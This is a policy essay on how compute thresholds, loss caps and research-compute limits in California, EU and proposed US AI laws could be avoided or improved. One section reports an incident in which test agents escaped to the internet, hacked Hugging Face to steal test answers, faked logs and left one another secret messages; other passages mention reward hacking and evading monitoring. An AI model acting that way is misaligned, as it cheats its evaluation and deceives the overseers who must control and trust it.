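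The count works because each run starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, but a distilled model can start from random parameters. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then use examples it generates to train a new model with slightly less compute. If the rule left out the first model's training, the second model would stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, and so could a third. It is uncertain whether each generation would improve enough to make this worthwhile. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments with reinforcement learning agents, not language models, in which reusing earlier models cut the compute needed to match them by a factor of 10 to 15, but cut the compute needed to surpass them by a factor of only 2 to 5.

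## The training compute of released models

Heavy inference and distillation let a developer build a strong model with relatively little training compute. If developers have done this to stay below a legal threshold, the training compute totals for their released models might show it, but few companies publish them. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and that some of these were at the frontier.

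Some of the most capable models of 2026 therefore seem to fall outside the definition of a "frontier model" in California's SB 53 and in the New York and Illinois laws that copy it. The EU's stricter duties still apply to any of them trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not say what he had counted. A developer might use 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ to write synthetic training data. The total would be 9 × 10²⁵ without the synthetic data and 1.1 × 10²⁶ with it. Including the compute used to train a teacher model could make the total several times higher.

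If the remaining Claude models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic is a frontier developer in California anyway and must publish a safety framework. Keeping its other models below that threshold would exempt it only from the duties that apply to each model, such as the release report.

### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI estimates training compute from what companies disclose and from reports about their chips and spending. In September 2025 it concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. In Epoch AI's account, OpenAI had found that more post-training could improve a model more cheaply than a larger pretraining run. Scaling up post-training on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and compute, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected the decrease to be temporary,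 with GPT-6 using more compute than GPT-4.5.

Other developers were using more. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the figures Ord reports for its pretraining and post-training add up to only about 2 × 10²⁶. That October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, had exceeded 10²⁶, but that other major developers would probably do so soon.

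David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave a newer and much higher figure of roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for leading models in remarks on 30 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). According to McCandlish's statement, some frontier models used less than a tenth of that. Both could be right if the largest runs reach 10²⁷ FLOP and other models come close to the same abilities with far less compute.

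Outside estimates are rarely precise enough to show which side of a threshold a model falls on. Suppose reporters learn that a company trained a model on 30,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At their rated speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, the chips could perform 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, but real training reaches only part of that speed. The total is 9.2 × 10²⁵ at 40% of the rated speed, just under the American threshold, and 1.04 × 10²⁶ at 45%, just over it.

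### Why a leading developer might use less

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The Reason Foundation, a think tank, wrote in its commentary *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. The law journal article on compute thresholds cited a doubling every nine months. The 10²⁶ figure dates from October 2023. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP then would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026, 38 months later, if efficiency doubled every 16 months, and about 5 × 10²⁴ if it doubled every nine.

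This explains how a strong model can be trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, but not why a leading company would stop there. It could get an even better model by using the same algorithms with more compute.

One reason to stop scaling up pretraining is that reinforcement learning has improved models with less compute, as it did for DeepSeek's R1. A company short of time and chips may gain more by applying it to a medium-sized model than by pretraining a larger one. The advantage shrinks as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, as xAI did with Grok 4.

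The cost of serving customers also keeps training totals down. A model with 100 billion active parameters is much cheaper to run than one with a trillion. If a developer trains the smaller one on 50 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

To reach 10²⁶ operations with a model of that size, the developer would need about 167 trillion tokens, more than ten times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. A company that wants a fast, cheap model will therefore tend to stay below the American threshold in pretraining, whether or not it knows about the law.

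The timing of GPT-5's release is evidence against the idea that OpenAI limited the model's training compute to avoid regulation. President Trump had revoked the executive order in January 2025, and Governor Newsom did not sign SB 53 until late September, so no American law with a 10²⁶ threshold was in force when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. OpenAI might have anticipated SB 53, but it had trained GPT-4.5, the larger model, while the order's reporting requirement was in force, so it does not seem to have been very worried about such requirements.

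SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so dates alone cannot rule out that that year's Claude models were kept below its threshold to avoid it. The incentives make this unlikely, however. A company that sells a model of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe must already evaluate it and report serious incidents, so it gains little by avoiding California's lighter duties. Anthropic has also proposed lowering the American threshold to a level that would probably cover its own models, which would be odd if it had designed them to stay below the current one.

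### The search for deliberate avoidance

No known direct evidence, such as a company statement or leaked document, shows that any developer has kept a model below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, or cut back a planned run, to avoid a law. Nobody has shown that models cluster just under either threshold.

That is weaker evidence than it would be in the car market. Ito and Sallee had official weights for over a thousand versions of cars a year. A study of AI models would have far fewer cases and would rely on compute estimates that can be wrong by a factor of two. A model that used 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could appear anywhere from 4.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁶, so the errors would hide a real cluster. A cautious developer would also stay well below the threshold, because California counts later reinforcement learning toward the total, and its models wouldn't cluster just under the threshold.

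The compute figures are also not missing at random. A developer that had redesigned a model to avoid the law would have a reason to withhold its training compute, and SB 53 does not require it to publish the total for a model below the threshold. Exact totals would help, but a low total would not show why the developer kept it low. To establish the motive, a regulator would need the original training plan and the reasons for changing it. Records of this kind sometimes survive for warships.

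### The attack on Hugging Face

Models outside a law's reach can still cause harm, and an incident in the summer of 2026 might seem to be an example. OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models, to steal the test's answers. They faked parts of their activity logs and left one another secret messages on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

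OpenAI disclosed the attack in July. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He did not say which threshold. The law requires a report only if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and the incident is of a listed kind, and most of the listed kinds involve serious harm.

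The harm test alone probably excluded the attack. A company must generally report unauthorised access or loss of control when it leads to injuries or damage (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis. Nobody has reported injuries or losses on that scale from the attack.

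Another provision comes closer to applying. A company must report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and it must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents faked logs during a test of hacking, not of deception, so a lawyer could argue that the first condition was met, but it would be harder to establish that the risk was materially greater.

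OpenAI has not published the training compute of the two models involved, so it is not known whether the compute line would also have excluded the attack. The state's other comments did not mention compute and seem to refer to the harm test. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every security breach. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report, which Mission Local took to mean thresholds of threat.

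A comparison with SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, supports the same reading. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the attack. The bill used the same 10²⁶ threshold, so he is right only if the models exceeded it. But it would have required reports of incidents that raised the risk of a critical harm, even if the harm had not happened. Herbosch (2026) finds in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same attack was reportable in Europe, and OpenAI did disclose it to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch warns that future incidents there may not be reportable.

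The attack is therefore good evidence that SB 53 defines incidents narrowly, but not that a dangerous model fell below a compute threshold. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, responded in August by asking California to extend it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents during a model's training and evaluation.

### California's November review

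In September Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols, and individuals' apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. The state published the review on 18 November.

The review summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without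 human input.

None of these headline recommendations changes the compute threshold. Wider incident reporting would address the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, and independent testing during training would cover models before their release. If the baseline standards actually applied to every AI company, the 10²⁶ threshold would matter much less, though the state would then have to decide what to require of a company with ten employees.

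The proposals are not yet law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement them. Legislators have narrowed such proposals before. They changed SB 53 to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's analysis. An earlier version of the bill would therefore have covered some of the models that McCandlish described. Legislators also raised the revenue test for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

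SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to report each year from 2027 on whether the law's definitions still work, but only the legislature can change them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this may be good enough in California, whose legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, but not in Congress, where an update can take years even when people agree on it. ARI wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers it covers.

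### Lowering the line to 10²⁵

Anthropic has proposed that federal law cover large developers' models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Sacks objected that a threshold so far below the compute of the leading models would impose costs on smaller companies and independent developers. He argued that better-funded laboratories could absorb those costs more easily and so gain an advantage.

The objection is strong against a 10²⁵ threshold that applies to every developer. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a run of that size cost about $7 million in 2024, which a modest start-up could afford. The objection is weaker against a rule limited to large developers, because a small company would not have to comply however much compute it used. EconoTimes' account of Sacks's remarks does not mention that restriction. A small company might still pay more for access to a covered model, and a growing company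 would face new duties once it reached the size limit for companies.

An expert in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article gives some support to Sacks's suspicion that large companies gain from regulation. The expert suggests that OpenAI's request for stricter rules in California could help it keep its lead by hindering competitors. Such a motive would be a reason to look closely at who has to comply, but it would not make the proposed line wrong.

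The larger disagreement is about which models need oversight. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition would burden relatively benign models. If the frontier is at 10²⁷, as Sacks says, a line at 10²⁵ covers many such models. But if some frontier models use less than 10²⁶, as McCandlish says, the present line misses models that lawmakers meant to cover. The companies have the training compute totals, and publishing them would do much to settle this.

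A lower threshold would also be harder to avoid. A large developer with a model at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is already under the American threshold, but would have to cut its training compute by a factor of eight to get under one of 10²⁵. At the rate implied by Ruiloba Portilla's token counts, the model would then need about 11 times as many tokens per answer to perform as well, which few companies would accept for a popular product. The lower threshold would also become outdated as algorithms improved. The compute needed for a given ability would fall tenfold in about four and a half years if efficiency doubled every 16 months, and in two and a half years if it doubled every nine months.

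### Triggers based on the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, instead of individual models. The rules could apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research and development passes a threshold. The company could not then escape its duties by training one model with less compute.

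California's law already combines the two approaches, since its heavier duties apply only to developers with both a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million. The table compares how several triggers apply to three invented developers. It assumes that "large" means revenue above $500 million and that the spending trigger is $1 billion a year. The first developer spends more than $1 billion a year but has no model above 10²⁶ operations.

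| Developer | SB 53 | 10²⁵ for everyone | 10²⁵ for large developers | Company spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $20 billion; model of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Revenue of $50 million; model of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| No revenue; spends $2 billion a year; model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Lighter duties only | Covered | Exempt | Covered |

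Only the spending trigger covers both rich developers and exempts the small one. A law could get the same result by combining a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold with a spending test, but the spending trigger alone doesn't require anyone to count FLOP.

The attack on Hugging Face gives Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument some support. It happened inside OpenAI during testing, so duties that begin when a company releases a model would have come too late. The failures were in the company's security and monitoring as well as in the models.

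The main objection is that a small company can also build something dangerous. AGORA's copy of SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 article gives DeepSeek as a current example. Its models were below 10²⁶ FLOP, yet in American government tests they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A spending trigger would also miss DeepSeek if the company spent as little as its published training costs suggest, and the objection gets stronger each year as training becomes cheaper.

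A company trigger also leaves open what a covered company must do about each model. A large firm may have hundreds, from spam filters to its most advanced agents, and testing them all to the same standard would be wasteful. Regulators would need a way to choose which to test, and could still use compute as the first filter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) places the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, along with how detailed their safety frameworks must be and how the state sorts incident reports.

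Spending is also a measured quantity, so companies could redesign around it. A developer might move researchers to a partner firm, rent a finished model instead of training one, or record research as ordinary product work. Counting affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue, would stop the simplest of these workarounds. The others would require the company to change its contracts, accounts or staff, which is usually harder than changing a training plan.

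## Proposed caps on pretraining loss and research compute

Spending and training compute measure what a company puts into its models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting a result of training, which is how well a model predicts text. Other proposals would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI research. None of these caps is in force, so nobody has redesigned a model to meet one, but critics have predicted how developers would respond.

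### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most modern AI methods harness abilities that come from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He wants developers to compare models by their pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) defines this loss as the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that a model gives to the correct tokens in a test text. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, its loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 ≈ 1.03.

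OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The scale is logarithmic, so these small differences matter. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70.

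OpenAI may reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at about 0.156 a year since February. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

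Pachocki proposes that developers voluntarily agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. These limits would rise when safety research had caught up, whereas the escalator clauses in the naval treaties raised limits when rivals built more.

OpenAI's chief scientist wants a common limit because he thinks a company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology to one that does not, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026). He prefers pretraining loss to benchmark scores as the measure to cap because benchmarks are open to interpretation and developers can game them. Benchmarks also go stale within months, Faisal notes in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a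 Speed Limit on AI* (2026).

A limit on loss would also avoid some of the problems of counting compute. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach a loss of 0.76 with half the compute, a compute threshold becomes less effective but a loss limit does not. Developers also could not get around a loss limit by splitting a training run among several sites or companies, or by expanding an old model into a larger one, because the limit applies to the resulting model's predictions. But developers measure loss before reinforcement learning and other later training, so the improvement that DeepSeek's student models got from imitating R1's answers would not count. Extra inference would not count either because, as Pachocki himself notes, step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's loss.

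In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover list and discuss the four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. All three work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

Pretraining losses from different companies are hard to compare because the companies use different test texts and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one model's tokenizer cuts the text into 1,000 tokens and the other's cuts it into 800 longer ones, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. A common test text and a correction for token length would remove most of this problem. Larsen and colleagues think a neutral third party could supply the text fairly easily.

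A loss figure also doesn't show what a model can do. Nobody could have predicted that advanced mathematics would appear at a loss of about 0.76. Nobody knows at what loss a model becomes able to carry out a particular kind of attack either, so where to set the limit is partly a guess.

The measure leaves out all progress made after pretraining, which turned out to be the most disputed of the four weaknesses.

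Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach. This floor is above zero because code contains arbitrary choices, such as variable names, that no model can predict perfectly. If the floor is 0.65, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same reduction removes 13%. A small reduction in loss could therefore mean a large or a small gain in ability.

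### Kaplan's figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, welcomed shared measures, and called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

His first objection is that loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. The table combines figures from Kaplan's post, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, with the public scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Anthropic's index is its internal counterpart to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

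| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | as above | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 | 142 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly equal loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. The two indexes differ by no more than about three points for any model, so the pattern does not depend on Anthropic's scoring method.

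The same figures show that pretraining matters too. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss only 0.028 lower, although its later training may also have been better.

All of these models appeared in 2024 and 2025, a period that favours Kaplan's argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress between them came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 was the main exception. Since GPT-5.3, loss has fallen sharply. A cap on loss would have barely slowed OpenAI in 2024, but it would probably slow the company much more now.

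The recent fall may be less sharp than it appears. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. One possible cause is that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a code test even if they had improved less at other things. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily raise a model's measured loss by changing how they train it or how they format the test. Companies have had little reason to do this because they normally want their models to score well, but a limit would give them a reason.

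Larsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, because it assigns a probability of zero to every token containing a Z and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Milder versions also raise the loss considerably, because the loss is an average of logarithms. If a model assigns a probability of one in a billion to one in every thousand correct tokens, those tokens alone add about 0.02 to its loss, nearly as much as OpenAI's loss used to fall in a year.

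This resembles how European carmakers optimised their cars for the laboratory test. Anyone who looked at the model would notice a missing letter. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could also find subtler changes by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model further to bring out abilities that its loss does not reveal.

Honest changes in method are harder to judge. Some developers may train models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, instead of predicting only the next token. Such a model might have a worse loss than expected for its abilities, even if its developer chose the method because it worked better. As with the long-stroke engine, an auditor would have to ask whether the developer would have made the same choice without the rule.

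### A push toward reinforcement learning

If a limit covers only pretraining, companies have more reason to put compute and researchers into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path", according to a 2026 article in The Rupture Brief about Pachocki's proposal. One concern is that reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to get the reward in ways its developer did not intend. A model trained only to predict text has had less practice at pursuing a goal.

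This is his most serious objection, because it means a limit could do harm as well as fail to help. It is also the least tested. Companies were already expanding reinforcement learning quickly without a limit, and nobody has measured how much faster they would do so with one.

Kaplan would track a model's overall ability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. By contrast, The Rupture Brief notes that a 30 November essay supporting limits, by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, named no outside verifier.

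Kaplan's measures track the danger more closely than loss does. A limit on overall ability would resemble the Japanese carmakers' agreement on 64 horsepower, which capped output directly. But engineers have an agreed way to measure an engine's power, whereas a score for overall ability depends on which tests it includes and how much inference the testers allow. Pachocki's complaints about benchmarks would apply to such a score, and a company near the limit would again have a reason to prefer a low one.

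### How fast models improve at the same loss

Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on loss would still allow. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, he studied reasoning models whose developers had published both the finished model and the pretrained model it was built from. He used all 19 such models with a public ECI score, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. The 19 models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

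Ivanov measured each pretrained model's loss on recent web text, code and other material, all of it newer than anything the models had trained on. He corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted an equation of the form

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The value of c is the improvement per year among models with the same loss. It came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores. By comparison, the best open-weight reasoning models as a group, whose loss was free to fall, improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing the two gives

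6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%,

with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this rate carried over to a world with a limit, progress would continue at about half its usual speed. A gain of 30 points would take a little over four years instead of two and a quarter.

The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or the mixed material. This weakens the suspicion that OpenAI's curve is misleading because it uses code. Narrowing the analysis, for example to one company's models, changed the estimate more, but the change was within the margin of error.

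Ivanov is unsure the figure would hold under a limit. The developers in his sample were free to divide their effort between pretraining and later training. A cap on pretraining would lead them to put more effort into later training, which might speed up progress at a fixed loss. Dupont rejected ordinary elasticities for fishing boats for a similar reason. Ivanov therefore describes a halving as the most a limit could achieve.

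A cap could also slow progress more than estimated. Reinforcement learning improves a model that already has some ability, and the gains may shrink if developers have to keep starting from pretrained models that are no stronger than before. Some open-weight developers also distil stronger closed models, so their own models would improve more slowly if a cap held back the closed ones.

In Kaplan's data, the 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 took about seven months, from May to December 2024. At 6.9 points a year, it would have taken more than two years. The jump came from the invention of reasoning models, and Ivanov's trend leaves it out because his sample contains only reasoning models. Another invention with as large an effect would make a limit on loss much weaker than his estimate implies.

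### An incomplete cap that might still help

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI. They accepted that companies might already have pretrained models strong enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone, and that such a system could then design better AI despite the limit. But they saw this as a reason to add further limits, not to reject this one. Once companies had agreed on any standard, they could amend it, as the naval powers did in 1930.

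They and Kaplan differ mainly over what would replace the lost progress. If a limit cut progress to 52% of its usual speed, as in Ivanov's estimate, each remaining point of progress would have to be about 1.9 times as dangerous for a year with the limit to be as risky as a year without it. Kaplan could therefore be right that the remaining progress would be more dangerous, but that alone would not be a sufficient argument against the limit. Nobody has a good estimate of how much more dangerous it would be.

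Larsen and colleagues worry more about an "overhang" of unused algorithmic progress. Researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods while the limit barred their companies from using them fully. If OpenAI stayed at a loss of 0.76 for a year while its methods improved at the 2026 rate, it could afterwards train a model with a loss of about 0.60, passing through the range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities. The drop would probably be smaller, since developers learn less without large training runs, but even half of it would bring the loss to 0.68.

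A company that broke the limit could make the same jump, and so could a rival that stole the methods. Japan's Mogami-class cruisers were similarly ready for heavier guns once the treaties no longer applied. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time does good. Governments or companies could also lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well, which requires some way of limiting research.

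### Limiting the share of compute for research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, a company without a limit uses 66% of its compute for such research. Under the scheme, it uses 20% for this research and 51% to serve customers.

Each company would record how many hours its chips spend on each job, with details such as who started it and which data it used. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into categories. It would then publish a report of the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. The report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as not advancing capabilities. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the first reports as part of the safety frameworks that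 SB 53 requires, and later reports in a form that carries real liability for false statements.

A cap on research's share of a company's compute lets the amount of research compute grow with the total. A company with a million chips that had to cut its research share from 66% to 20% would go from 660,000 research chips to 200,000. If its stock of chips doubled every year, it would reach 3.3 million in about 21 months and could again use 660,000 for research. The rule is also attribute-based, like the Japanese fuel-economy targets that became easier for heavier cars, because the limit on research depends on how much compute the company uses to serve customers. At 20%, every four chips that serve customers allow one more for research. A company might therefore cut its prices to attract users it would not otherwise want. Customers would benefit, and the extra compute would not go directly into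 research, but the company would be allowed to do more research.

California legislators are considering a similar limit. On 7 December 2026 Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, sponsored by Attorney General Rob Bonta. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of compute that leading developers can use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. Every month they would report how much compute went to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies but did not name them.

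The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. That is much faster than the process under SB 53, which lets only the legislature change the compute threshold. Quarterly reviews could keep the limits from becoming outdated as each hour of computing achieves more, but they would also give companies a reason to lobby the office four times a year.

### Safety research and capabilities research

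All of these proposals need a boundary between work that counts and work that does not.

| Proposal | Boundary | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's limits on loss | Pretraining and later training | Worked examples of reasoning that a developer adds near the end of pretraining |
| Dean and Larsen's reallocation | Research that advances capabilities and other research | A test of hacking skill that could also serve as a training exercise |
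| The Bonta and Becker bill | Self-improvement and other uses of AI | An AI agent that fixes an error in training software for a human engineer |

Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and any internal use of AI that supports these activities. They acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as work outside it cannot do much to advance capabilities.

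The broad definition could discourage some safety work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for safety and also makes a better product. If it counts as capabilities research, it competes for the same 20% as projects that only make models stronger, and a company may drop it. A narrow definition would protect this work, but would give companies a reason to describe commercial projects as safety research.

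An earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is meant to spare auditors from judging what counts as safety work. It suggests that companies use at least, for example, 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. At most 5% would remain for everything else. Auditors would check only whether the company had published the work. A company could still use the 25% to improve its models, but its competitors would get the results too, which removes much of the benefit. However, publication could spread a powerful method to everyone, and some of the most important safety research, such as work on dangerous biological knowledge, may be unsafe to publish.

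Serving customers also overlaps with research when a company trains new models on the answers its products give. Dean and Larsen would report that compute separately. In their example of a company without limits, this compute makes up 2% of the total.

The California bill's central term, recursive self-improvement, may be even harder to apply. AI-assisted research ranges from an engineer accepting a few lines of code that a model suggested to an AI system designing and training its successor without human input. Most of it falls between these extremes, and a company could shift its position in that range by having a person approve each step, while the AI did nearly as much of the thinking as before. Even a complete ban would need to define the term. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package, introduced the same day, that would temporarily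 ban self-improving AI.

The waiting period in the bill relies on dates, which are easier to check than purposes. Lifland and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which a company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. An auditor would need to determine only which model was used on a project and when that model's training ended, not whether the project was about safety. But developers often keep training a model after they start using it, so the rule would have to define how much further training makes it a new model and restarts the wait.
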